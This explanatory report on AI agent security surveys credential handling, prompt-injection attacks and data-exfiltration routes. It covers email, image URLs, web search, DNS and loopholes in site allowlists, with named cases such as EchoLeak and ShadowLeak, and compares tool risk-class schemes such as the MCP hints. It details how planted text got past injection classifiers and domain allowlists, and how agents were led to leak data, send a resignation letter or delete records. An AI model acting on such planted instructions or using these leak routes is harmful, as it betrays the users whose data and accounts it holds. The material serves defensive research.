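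The researchers collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums between January and July 2026. Two language models picked out possible security reports, and human reviewers kept 162 posts. They also kept 180 of the 358 security-tagged issues in OpenClaw's repository. They labelled each report using CWE, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, assigning more than one label if a report described several problems. This produced 521 labels of 59 types, which they sorted into eight categories.

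| Category | What the reports typically describe | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Missing access checks or overly broad permissions | 184 | 35.3% |
| Exposure | Private data visible in replies, logs or dashboards | 96 | 18.4% |
| Injection | Untrusted content that influences the model or a tool | 87 | 16.7% |
| Execution | Unsafe add-ons that inherit the agent's rights | 61 | 11.7% |
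| Secrets | Poorly protected passwords and keys | 35 | 6.7% |
| Network | Services open to the internet by mistake | 22 | 4.2% |
| Resources | Runaway loops and costs | 18 | 3.5% |
| Monitoring | Missing logs, alerts or approvals | 18 | 3.5% |

The 6.7 percent for secrets understates the role of credentials because that category mostly covers careless storage, as in one user's complaint that OpenClaw keeps logins and bank tokens "in basic text files". Keys that appear in a chat or a log can instead count under the exposure category, and an agent's use of an account in ways its owner never intended counts under access. For example, one user connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and found it sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

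The figures measure what people report, not how often harm occurs. A label means a report contains evidence of a weakness, but Akhond and colleagues didn't check whether anyone could exploit it. Some of the Reddit posts are general warnings about what a malicious email might do.

### Scopes, lifetimes and brokers

Akhond and colleagues also extracted 543 pieces of advice from the comments on those Reddit posts. The most common advice, at 27 percent, was to restrict what the agent may access. One user recommended giving the agent its own GitHub token that can only create pull requests. In the Invariant Labs demonstration, private data leaked through a pull request, so a token like that protects private code only if it also excludes the private repositories.

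Narrow scopes limit what either a thief or a hijacked agent can do with a credential. They are hard to choose because someone has to predict what the agent will need, and Invariant Labs complains that the permissions on ordinary tokens are often too rigid for agents. For company-wide assistants, Goel suggests on-behalf-of tokens, which restrict the assistant to the rights of whichever employee is asking. This closes the gap in the last of Goel's scenarios, but an assistant that reads planted text can still misuse any of that employee's rights.

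A short token lifetime protects only against theft, and only if the token expires before the thief uses it. A token that expires after an hour is useless to an attacker who finds it in a published file the next day. In Adversa's test, however, the keys arrived in 28 seconds, which would leave an attacker most of the hour. An attacker who hijacks the agent does not need to steal the token, because the agent can use it for as long as it is valid, and the host will normally renew it if the task continues.

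A credential broker is a separate program that holds the real key outside the agent's environment. The agent sends its request without a key, or with a meaningless placeholder. The broker checks that the request is going to the right service, adds the key and forwards the request, and the agent receives only the reply. The key never appears in the agent's files or context, so an instruction to print every environment variable would not reveal it. This extends the benefit of Goel's cleaned-out environment to tasks that need a login. NHI Management Group, an industry body, advises moving keys out of configuration files and into environment variables. This helps keep them out of published repositories, but it is a weaker measure than a broker because an agent with a shell can still read them.

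A broker does not stop an attacker from using a key through the agent, since the broker's purpose is to let the agent use the key. Like a broker, an MCP server holds the token and returns only results to the model, but the attack on GitHub users still worked.

An attacker who can only use credentials in place can still gain access as lasting as if they had stolen them. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack on Comet users who were logged in to 1Password, a service that stores passwords in an encrypted vault. Planted text led the agent to collect secrets from the open vault and send them to the attacker. In another version, the agent changed the account's password and extracted the recovery material, which gave the attacker control of the account. Perplexity and 1Password have since strengthened their products. A broker that forwards every request to an approved service would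 be vulnerable to the same kind of attack if that service lets users create keys or reset passwords, so the broker needs rules about actions as well as destinations.

A broker that serves many users is also an attractive target. NHI Management Group cites Smithery, a registry that hosts MCP servers, where a single bug exposed tokens that would have let an attacker run code on more than 3,000 of those servers. The group recommends that each client keep its own credentials and supply them only when making a request.

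To counter attacks that misuse an agent's token without stealing it, Invariant Labs proposes limiting the agent to one repository per session, which can be any repository the token covers. The company's own commercial product can enforce this rule. After reading a stranger's issue in a public repository, the agent can't open a private one in the same session, even though the token would allow it. The rule also blocks tasks that need two repositories in one session, such as copying a fix from one to the other.

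## Outbound email and the other ways data can leave

In the attack on GitHub users, private data left through a pull request. An outbound channel is any route that can carry data to where an attacker can read it. Email is the most obvious one, and it gives an attacker more than a pull request does.

### What a mail connection gives an attacker

An email tool usually takes a recipient, body text and attachments, and the model fills in all of them. The recipient can be anyone with an email address, so the attacker doesn't need an account on any system the victim uses. The body can contain an access key or a summary of a contract, and attachments can carry whole files. The message comes from the user's real account, so the recipient has good reason to trust it. Once it reaches another company's server, the sender generally can't recall it.

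Email is also a source of malicious instructions, because anyone can write to an inbox. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can email the agent and tell it what to do. The attack in the conference example needed three tools, but a single mail connection can be enough. The attacker's message arrives in the inbox, the other messages there contain private data, and the agent can use the send function to pass that data to the attacker.

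Willison imagines an attacker sending a message that instructs the assistant to forward the user's password-reset emails and delete the originals. The attacker could use those emails to take over the user's accounts on other services, so a mailbox effectively stores credentials even if it contains no passwords.

### Theft, impersonation and spread

Impersonating a user may not involve any private data, and unlike data theft, it doesn't require a channel that the attacker can read. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack found by a model that OpenAI had trained to search for injections. The model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. A filter that scans outgoing mail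 for secrets would not have flagged the letter. OpenAI used attacks of this kind to train a more resistant model for Atlas. An attacker could also use an agent's email access for phishing, since a false invoice is more convincing from a colleague's real account.

An attack can also spread from one inbox to the next. In *ZombieAgent*, the security company Radware planted an email that made ChatGPT collect addresses from the user's inbox and pass them to Radware's server, which then sent the same email to each address. The recipients got it from a stranger, but an agent with a send tool could send it from an account they know. Either way, the attack spreads only to people whose own agents read the email and follow its instructions.

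Radware also made the theft continue after the first session. A file shared by the user planted two rules in ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps between conversations. One rule made ChatGPT follow the instructions in an email from the attacker whenever the user sent ChatGPT a message. The other made it save any sensitive information the user mentioned.

### An assistant that could not send email

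Removing the send tool, the simplest response, does not stop every leak. In January 2025, the company Aim Security found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, even though Copilot could not send email by itself. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* how this attack, registered as CVE-2025-32711, got data out.

It relied on the fact that a web address can carry data as well as a destination. Whoever runs a website can usually read the full address of every requested page or image in the site's logs. If an agent adds a password to the end of an address on the attacker's site and any program then opens that address, the attacker gets the password.

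In EchoLeak, the attacker emails an employee. The message is worded like an ordinary business request to a person, which got it past Microsoft's prompt injection classifier. The attack takes effect when the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material. The planted text leads Copilot to include an image in its answer, with confidential details in the image's address. The program displaying the answer loads images automatically, so it requests that address even if the employee clicks nothing.

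Microsoft had two safeguards against this. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed links written in an alternative notation. The browser also loaded images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it, so the attacker could route the request through Microsoft.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak from a production system. That claim is doubtful because, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger reported in early 2023 a leak from ChatGPT that needed no click. Bing Chat had the same problem until Microsoft restricted its images in May 2023.

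An attack can arrive through a public form instead of an email. In September 2025 the security company Noma disclosed an attack on Agentforce, the platform Salesforce's customers use to run AI agents. The attacker planted text in a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent collected the email addresses of other potential customers and put them into the address of an image.

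Salesforce also allowed images only from approved sites, but one approved domain had expired. Noma's researchers registered it for about five dollars, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly, so the security controls recorded only normal traffic to a trusted domain. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce recovered the domain and now prevents its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) reports that Capsule Security later found other ways to extract company data through public forms, in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both companies have issued patches.

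### Web tools that only seem to read

A web search sends information out as well as bringing it in. The workspace app Notion introduced agents in version 3.0 in September 2025, and Willison's *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents* describes a demonstration that Abi Raghuram published a day later. Raghuram hid instructions in a PDF as white text on a white background. The user only had to upload the file and ask for a summary, according to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025). The agent then read a list of clients, put their names and revenue into a web address and passed the address to its search tool, which contacted the attacker's server.

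Notion improved its detection of injections and also limited how data can leave. Users now have to approve any suspicious or model-generated link before an agent opens it, and administrators can turn off web access altogether.

*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) shows that the same tool can both bring in malicious instructions and send data out. An agent with access to a company's internal documents finds a manipulated blog post through its search tool. The planted text leads the agent to look up confidential information and send it out in a second call to the search tool.

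Data from a mailbox can also leave through the web. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes such an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that can spend half an hour reading sources for a report. The user had connected Gmail and asked for research on the day's emails. A planted email led the agent to find an employee's name and home address in another message and submit them to the attacker's server, which was presented as a compliance service. According to OpenAI, this email worked against ChatGPT half the time.

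Radware's early attempts failed because the agent refused direct requests and tended to search for a suspicious address instead of opening it. The attack became reliable once the email also got the model to encode the personal details, so that the software carrying out the request received only a harmless-looking string. Radware reports a 100 percent success rate, twice OpenAI's figure. Both figures could be right, since neither company gives the number of attempts and Radware had several versions of the email.

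The request came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer that monitored its own network and computers couldn't have seen it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

### Forms, previews and name lookups

Attackers can collect stolen data through services they don't run. An agent that can comment on a public project, or edit a document that outsiders can open, can leak data even if its host blocks every other connection. Willison describes an attack on the email app Superhuman that used a Google Form. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a planted message led the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other emails to the attacker's form. This was possible because the app loaded images from Google's document site, where opening a form's address can also fill in the form.

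Chat apps such as Slack and Telegram can fetch a linked page to show a preview before anyone clicks the link, so a link in an agent's message can leak data as soon as it arrives. PromptArmor, a security company, says this affects OpenClaw by default when people use it through Telegram.

Even a blocked connection can leak data through the Domain Name System, which translates a site's name into the numerical address that computers use. A computer normally looks up the name before it connects. If the name belongs to the attacker's domain, the lookup usually reaches a server that the attacker controls, because that server holds the address. If an agent puts a key in the first part of the name, the attacker can receive it this way even if a firewall then refuses the connection. A name can have at most about 250 characters, so a large file would take many lookups, but many API keys fit into one.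 Ordinary network commands in a shell trigger these lookups, so a sealed sandbox has to block or filter the lookups as well as the connections.

Willison calls the possible exits "almost limitless". Developers therefore often try to list the permitted destinations instead of the forbidden ones.

### Lists of permitted sites

Copilot and Agentforce both had a list of allowed domains, and Superhuman's rule for images worked the same way. Willison describes two more failures. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files, could by default contact only certain domains, including Anthropic's own. PromptArmor got around this by giving the agent an attacker's Anthropic key, which the agent used to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The default list for Google's coding tool Antigravity included a service for recording web requests, which anyone can use to collect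 data.

| Product | Permitted destination | How an attacker could receive the data |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A Microsoft Teams service | The service forwarded requests to any address |
| Salesforce Agentforce | An expired domain | Anyone could register the domain |
| Superhuman | Google's document site | Anyone can create a form there |
| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's API | Anyone can open an account there |
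| Google Antigravity | A site that records web requests | Anyone can create a log there |

In each case the host checked the site's name, but the name didn't determine who could read the data. A well-known, trustworthy company may still let strangers store things on its site. A short list of services where only the user's organisation can read what arrives is much safer, provided someone keeps checking who owns the domains and whether they forward requests.

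A short list of trusted sites would be of little use to an agent doing research across the web. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why the company didn't rely on such a list. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can start on a trusted domain and end on the attacker's. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, and people can learn to click through those without thinking.

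### How Safe Url works

OpenAI's alternative, Safe Url, checks the exact address against those found by the company's crawler, a program that records public web addresses much as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address it has found is unlikely to contain a particular user's private data.

The check runs when the agent is about to load an address automatically, whether to read an article or display an image. If the address matches one in the crawler's records, the agent can load it without asking. Otherwise, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user the address with a warning that it may include information from the conversation. After a warning, the page opens only if the user chooses to go ahead.

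An address that the user types into the chat also seems to count as safe for that session, according to Embrace The Red. OpenAI applies Safe Url to pages and bookmarks that the agent opens in Atlas, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research. It describes Safe Url as a second line of defence for the rare cases when the model doesn't refuse the attacker's request.

OpenAI promises only to prevent an agent from quietly leaking user data through the URL itself. It doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy, that it contains no harmful instructions or that the site won't try to manipulate the user. A page that passes the check can still contain planted text that leads the agent to leak data another way.

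Data can also leak through approved addresses, because the agent's choice of address carries information. If an attacker has N approved pages, each visit can reveal up to log₂ N bits. With 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, the agent can spell out a name one character at a time. With 1,024 pages, each visit can reveal 10 bits, so two visits are enough for a six-digit login code.

Radware's ZombieAgent attack used this method to get around an earlier rule that ChatGPT could open addresses only exactly as it had received them. The planted email supplied a ready-made address for each character, with a separate set for each position to keep the characters in order. Radware reported the attack in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in December. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a public index or the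 user supplied it in the chat.

An attacker now has to get the pages indexed first, but Embrace The Red notes that a fairly large blog probably has 36 indexed pages already. It suggests stopping the agent from requesting the same address twice in a session, which would make it hard to send repeated letters. Embrace The Red still describes Safe Url as a significant improvement, and its bigger concern is that some of OpenAI's own developers may not know to use it. An earlier version of Safe Url was missing from ChatGPT's apps for Mac and iPhone.

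Anthropic had the same problem with a similar rule. Claude's web-fetching tool could open addresses that came from the user, search results or links on pages it had already fetched, but not ones that Claude had composed. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had built a site of nested links that led Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer letter by letter. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages, which also makes ordinary browsing harder.

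Outsiders can't easily tell how much these checks contribute. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports that attacks on the ChatGPT product leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, while attacks on the model through the API leaked data in up to 100 percent of trials. Working safeguards in the product would produce such a difference, but the researchers couldn't see inside the product and don't attribute the difference to any one cause.

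### Fixed recipients and drafts

Safe Url has no direct equivalent for email, since a new message is supposed to contain text that nobody has published before. A developer can instead limit recipients to an approved list, which is easier than listing safe websites because a company usually knows who reads each of its mailboxes. The recipient is a separate field in the tool call, so the host can check it against the list with ordinary code. O'Reilly recommends fixed checks of this kind over asking another model whether an action looks dangerous, because planted text could fool that model too.

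PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* shows that a list of approved recipients can fail even when the user is the only one on it. In May 2026, Copilot Cowork needed approval to send email or Teams messages to anyone but the user. PromptArmor planted instructions in a skill file that the user had uploaded. The agent then sent the user a Teams message with images whose addresses contained download links that worked for anyone who had them. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images, which passed the links to the attacker. The attack worked in all five trials, and also with Claude Opus 4.7, the stronger of the two models tested.

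A recipient list therefore also needs a rule about content, such as allowing only plain text with no images from outside sites. The list does little against impersonation. The resignation letter went to the user's own chief executive, who would probably be on any list of permitted colleagues. Planted text could also spread between colleagues who are on one another's lists.

With draft-only email, the agent writes a message but a person has to send it. This allows correspondence with strangers, which a fixed list of recipients would block, and it would have kept the resignation letter from being sent automatically. The protection depends on how carefully the user reads the draft. Some data could also leak before the user decides whether to send it, because a mail program might load a draft's images as soon as the user opens it. Atlas comes close to this arrangement, since OpenAI designs its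 agents to ask for confirmation before they send an email.

Neither a recipient list nor a drafts folder limits what an agent can send over the web. ShadowLeak took data from Gmail and sent it out through a browsing tool, so neither method would have stopped it.

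## The view that each tool should carry its own risk class

Draft-only email is a rule about a single tool. The host applies it the same way regardless of what the agent has read or what else it can do. Many developers would like to handle every tool this way, by giving each one a risk class that determines whether the host runs a call, asks the user first or refuses it.

Giving each tool its own risk class lets someone who knows the tool choose the class in advance, with the code and documentation at hand, and the choice then holds for every session. The host looks the tool up in a list, so the decision doesn't depend on a model that planted text might mislead. An auditor can read the list and challenge an entry. If the classes are right, users see approval requests for payments and deletions but not for every search, so they have more reason to read each request.

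*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by the open software-security community OWASP, describes an attack that a risk class for each tool could prevent. An assistant only has to summarise a user's incoming mail, but the developer has picked a mail extension that can also send messages. A planted email makes the assistant search the inbox and forward sensitive messages to the attacker. The developer could have prevented this by choosing an extension that only reads mail, logging in to the mail service with read-only rights, or making the user press "send" on every draft. A developer who had to assign a risk class to each function before connecting it would probably have noticed that the extension could send mail.

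OWASP calls the general problem excessive agency, meaning that an agent has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires. It rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's 2026 list of the main risks to language model applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real incidents for that list. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, thinks expert judgement and the incident data agree most clearly on this risk.

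### What a class could measure

In January 2025, about 140 experts discussed how to sort agents' tools at a workshop hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and CAISI, its centre for AI standards. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* lists seven approaches that came up:

- what the tool does
- what it can reach, and whether it can write as well as read
- how much harm it could do, and whether anyone could reverse it
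- how reliably it works
- the form in which the model uses it, such as text or robot commands
- how easily people can observe its effects
- how much discretion the agent has in using it

The participants didn't settle on one of these, and some suggested combining several.

Few of the seven depend on the tool alone. NIST acknowledges that a tool's risk class depends on how the tool is deployed. For example, a database tool that is harmless when it reads a list of public holidays is dangerous when it reads medical records.

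NIST worked out two of the approaches in more detail. One sorts tools by function into perception, reasoning and action. The other combines a tool's permissions with its environment. Permissions are read-only, write within set limits, or general write, and the environment is either trusted or untrusted. An agent that researches a question on the open web has read-only access in an untrusted environment. A coding agent in a trusted repository has general write access. An agent that controls a whole computer has general write access in an untrusted environment.

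A tool's environment can change while the tool stays the same. Cline's repository stopped being a trusted environment once any GitHub user could trigger its agent.

### From a class to a rule

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to rate every tool as low, medium or high risk. The factors include whether the tool can write or only read, whether its actions are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The rating then triggers an automatic step, such as pausing for further checks before a high-risk call or referring the matter to a person. OpenAI wants people to oversee actions such as cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments until there is more confidence in the agent. The guide gives no formula for weighing the factors, so two careful developers could rate the same tool differently.

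The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has more specific labels, which a server's developer attaches to each tool's definition. Since March 2025, these have included four yes-or-no hints. The protocol's maintainers give each hint a default value and an example of how a host could use it.

| Hint | Question it answers | Default | What a host could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation request if the answer is yes |
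| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something, and not only add to it? | Yes | Show a warning before the call |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | No | Retry after a failure if the answer is yes |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside entities? | Yes | Check the output for untrusted content |

If a server's author provides no labels, the host should by default treat the tool as one that can change and destroy things and that reaches the outside world. A forgotten label should therefore lead to an unnecessary question rather than an unsafe call. But many servers have no labels, and hosts differ in how strictly they follow the defaults.

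Three of the hints mainly help the host decide what to do before a call. openWorldHint also matters afterwards, because a tool that connects to outside systems can return planted text. This hint is the least precise of the four, since "outside" could mean beyond the user's computer or beyond the company's network. The maintainers advise treating whatever counts as external for a given tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

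So far, hosts mostly use the hints to decide when to ask for confirmation. According to the maintainers, no host shows the hints in its approval requests or lets users filter tools by them. The closest widely used feature is a read-only mode in GitHub's MCP server, which about 17 percent of its users turn on. Developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead. Large companies want more labels than MCP has.

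### Four tools under two schemes

This table shows how the schemes differ on four familiar tools: a file reader, a web page fetcher, an email sender and a shell. OpenAI has not published ratings for them, so the ratings in the last column come from applying its factors literally. The hints are the ones an honest author would choose.

| Tool | MCP hints | What a host would probably do | Rating by OpenAI's factors |
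|---|---|---|---|
| File reader | Read-only, no outside contact | Run it without asking | Low, because it changes nothing and costs nothing |
| Web fetcher | Read-only, outside contact | Run it without asking, then check the page | Low, because it changes nothing and needs no account |
| Mail sender | Can make changes, not destructive, outside contact | Ask, with no special warning | High, because a sent message is irreversible and comes from the user's account |
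| Shell | Can make changes, destructive, unsafe to repeat, outside contact | Ask, with a warning | High, because it can do irreversible damage with the user's full rights |

The two schemes differ most clearly on sending email. MCP distinguishes destructive changes from additive ones, and sending an email only adds a message. The maintainers tell authors to mark additive tools as non-destructive, which would include an email tool. OpenAI considers reversibility, which puts email in the highest class because a sent message can't be undone. A host that asked for confirmation only before destructive calls would have sent the resignation letter to the user's chief executive without asking.

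Either scheme lets the web fetcher run freely. MCP at least flags the pages the fetcher returns, whereas OpenAI's factors don't cover untrusted output, and its guide lists web search among the tools that retrieve data. OWASP is much stricter and groups fetching a web address with running a shell command, as open-ended functions that developers should avoid where possible. The attacks on Notion and Deep Research, which sent private data out through web tools, support OWASP's position.

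The file reader also gets the lowest rating, even if the files include a company's production keys. A developer could justify a higher rating on the grounds that the tool reads with all the user's permissions, but neither scheme has a criterion for how sensitive the results are. An agent with only the two lowest-rated tools could follow instructions on a web page, read a key and leak it by including it in the next URL it fetches.

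Both schemes put the shell in their most cautious class. However, accurate hints for a shell are the same as the defaults for an unlabeled tool, so they give the host no new information.

### Classing 177,436 tools

The largest attempt to classify agents' tools comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The classification was meant for monitoring what agents can do, not for deciding which calls to allow. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) searched GitHub and the Smithery registry for public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026 and found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, unrated projects and entries that weren't servers left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

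A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then labelled the tools. The first label follows NIST's division by function. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. The second separates narrow tools, which work in a constrained environment such as one company's service, from general ones, such as a web browser or a tool that runs arbitrary code.

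To rate the stakes, Stein matched each tool to an occupation in O*NET, a US government database of jobs. O*NET surveys workers about how their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation and finances. Stein counted a tool as high-stakes if its occupation scored above 75 out of 100, medium-stakes from 50 to 75 and low-stakes below that. This method measures the profession more than the tool. The medical tools in the collection, for instance, typically process images and can't authorise prescriptions.

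To check the model's labels, fourteen people each labelled 100 tools as perception, reasoning or action, and they agreed with the model 81 percent of the time. Six experts did the same for servers, labelling them narrow or general, and agreed 72 percent of the time, which was only fair agreement after allowing for chance. It seems easier to judge whether a tool acts than how far it reaches. That is a problem for classing shells and browsers, where reach is the main concern.

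Action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of use over the 16 months. Among servers published by registered companies, the share rose from 21 to 71 percent. Tools for controlling browsers and computers drove much of the increase. Stein measured use by downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the servers, and counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. A popular server with many action tools therefore weighs heavily, and the figures don't show whether an agent ever called any of those tools. Only 36 percent of published tools were action tools, and about half were for perception.

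The study shows that one model can apply a simple class to a huge number of tools with reasonable consistency, which supports the claim that labelling is practical. It also suggests that the simplest class is becoming less useful, because a host that required approval for every action tool would require it for most of what developers install. Stein expects future monitoring to need finer distinctions among actions, such as how long their effects last and whether anyone can reverse them.

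### Labels written by strangers

Whoever writes an MCP server also writes the labels for its tools, and that person may be an attacker. A malicious server can label a tool read-only and then use it to delete the user's files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem when the labels were under review and wondered how a host could use a label it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that hosts should ignore every label from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title.

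As a compromise, the designers called all the labels hints and required hosts to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server, but left each host to decide how much weight to give them. This works best for a company that runs its own servers, since it can check the code and write the labels itself. Most hosts, however, treat a server as trusted once a user installs it, so someone who installs an unknown server from the internet tends to accept its labels too.

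A developer can also mislabel a tool in good faith. For example, Trail of Bits ran code through a search tool that its developer could have honestly marked as read-only. A host that trusted that label would have run the attack without asking for approval.

Cautious defaults don't help in either case, because they apply only when a label is missing. One response is to stop relying on the labels. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* tells developers to leave approvals on for every MCP operation, "including reads and writes". This gives the user a chance to stop a dishonest server or notice when a file reader opens a file of keys. But if the host asks for approval of every operation, the classes no longer reduce how often it asks.

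MCP's maintainers recommend using labels from untrusted servers only as information for the user. If a tool must not be able to send data out, they recommend blocking its outbound connections with network controls or a sandbox. Labels can then still spare the user unnecessary approval requests, and the connections stay blocked even if a label is false.

### A mail search on its own

The maintainers argue that even with honest, accurate labels, a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous in itself, because the risk depends on the agent's other tools. If an agent can only search mail and answer its user in plain text, a planted message can distort the answer but can't send the other messages to anyone. If the agent can also fetch web pages, the same search tool, with the same label, can supply both the attacker's instructions and the data to steal.

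The maintainers cite a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. They conclude that risk is a property of the session, not of any one server, because users routinely combine servers.

OWASP (2025) recognises the same difficulty in its separate list for agents, which it compiled with more than 100 specialists. One of the ten entries is tool misuse, which Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* defines as the misuse of legitimate tools through means such as "unsafe chaining". Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads the list, gives an example in *Agentic Security*. An attacker tricks an agent assigned a routine clean-up task into treating valid records as old ones. The agent deletes them, then uses its permitted email tool to send a summary and the affected data to an outsider.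 Sotiropoulos points out that such a sequence can stay within policy at every step.

Giving each tool a risk class would still help somewhat here. A host that required confirmation before every deletion would give the user a chance to stop the attack early, provided that the request showed which records would be deleted. Risk classes would do less against an attack that only leaks data, because its first steps only read data and look harmless on their own.

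Supporters of labels can reply that a host can pass them to a policy engine, a program that applies written rules to tool calls, instead of treating each label as a final decision. The maintainers give the example of a rule that blocks open-world tools in any session that has accessed private data. Such a rule can still work with some wrong labels if the engine also has other evidence, such as which company runs the server. This is a good use of labels, but supporters who make this reply give up much of their original claim, because the host's decision now depends on a rule about the combination of tools.

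### Tools too broad for one class

A shell can list the files in a folder or delete them all, and its risk class has to cover both. If the host requires approval for every command, the developer has to approve many harmless ones, but forbidding the shell would make most coding agents useless. OWASP's list of agent risks includes this danger as unexpected code execution. Sotiropoulos illustrates it with Auto-GPT, an early agent that read an attacker's web page, ran the commands it found there and then escaped its container.

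OWASP recommends replacing broad tools with narrow ones. An application that needs to save its results to a file, for example, would give its agent a tool that only writes files instead of a shell. The tool's risk class then has a clear meaning. This approach suits applications with a fixed job, but it is harder to apply to a coding agent, which has to run whatever programs a project uses.

Risk classes work well for narrow tools. A tool for transferring cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose and an obvious risk, as Stein points out, and a rule that requires a person to authorise large transfers would be easy to write. Such rules would apply to many servers, since public MCP servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But general-purpose tools also rose, from 41 to 50 percent of downloads, and nearly all of that use came from servers that can act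 as well as read. A browser tool has the same class whether it downloads a file the user needs or a piece of malware. Stein suggests that future hosts could base permission on the context of each call.

In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) of Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) propose assigning risk classes to an agent's capabilities, meaning the kinds of action it can carry out by itself, rather than to its tools. They argue that several products may do the same thing, as competing search services do, and that one product may do many things. GitHub's MCP server, for example, can both read proposed changes and add code to a project. Separate rules for every product, they argue, would be inconsistent and soon out of date.

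GovTech's framework has 13 capabilities, including code execution, internet access, file and data management, business transactions and official communication. An organisation then draws up a register of risks. Each entry links part of the system, such as a capability, to a way it can fail and the resulting harm. For example, one entry covers prompt injection through malicious websites, a risk that combines internet access with manipulation by outsiders. The register also lists technical controls for each risk, and the most basic controls are compulsory. Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* explains that Singapore's national framework for AI agents refers organisations to GovTech's framework for sample controls.

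This approach describes a shell better than a single rating does. An unrestricted shell provides code execution, file management, internet access and system management, so the assessment includes the risks and controls for each. Email fits less neatly. The "official communication" capability covers only messages that formally represent an organisation and go out without human oversight, so adding an approval step changes which capabilities the agent has. An organisation therefore has to assess the whole system before it can assign the labels, which is less simple than classing a tool once for every agent.

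### Proposed labels for trust and sensitivity

MCP's four hints don't show whether a tool returns private data, or whether a stranger could have written what it returns. Several proposals would fill these gaps. Employees of GitHub and OpenAI wrote one that would add trust and sensitivity labels, after running into the problem in their own MCP systems. Other proposals would add individual hints for secrets, unsafe output and trusted tools, or a larger set for company governance.

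With labels like these, the host could mark the file reader in the earlier example as a tool that returns sensitive data and the web fetcher as one that returns untrusted content, instead of treating both as equally harmless. After a call to the web fetcher, the host could treat the whole session as tainted, meaning that untrusted content may have influenced it, and ask for approval more often. This would add checks on the model's later actions without making the model any better at resisting the planted text.

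The maintainers want every proposed label to change how a host behaves. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, objected to an early draft of the governance proposal because he couldn't see what a host would do differently. The maintainers also distinguish hints from contracts. A hint should be useful even if some servers get it wrong. If a protection fails whenever the label is false, they want the host or the authorisation system to enforce that protection instead. A label that marks a tool as trusted has trouble meeting that standard when the tool's own author supplies it.

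Even an accurate new label would be crude if it applied to every call. A mail tool may return a colleague's note in one call and a stranger's message in the next, and a fixed label would mark both the same way. In April 2026, the Model Context Protocol project set up an interest group, led by people from GitHub and OpenAI, to consider these questions. Its members are discussing labels that can change from one call to the next, and labels on individual responses, which would describe the returned data rather than only the tool. The group can only make recommendations, since changes to the protocol go through a separate process.

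## The view that risk lies in the combination of tools in one session

A label on each response would identify for the host what a tool has just returned, but the danger of that response still depends on what else the agent can do. Some security researchers therefore assess the whole session, including everything the agent can read and do within one context.

### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Willison gave this view its best-known form, the lethal trifecta. An agent has it if it combines:

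- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data to an attacker

Willison considers an agent easy to trick into handing over private data if it can access that data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. Removing any one of these capabilities prevents the theft. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker can't reach the agent, and without external communication the data stays where it is. A developer can therefore protect the data without predicting how an attacker will word the planted text or how well the model will resist it.

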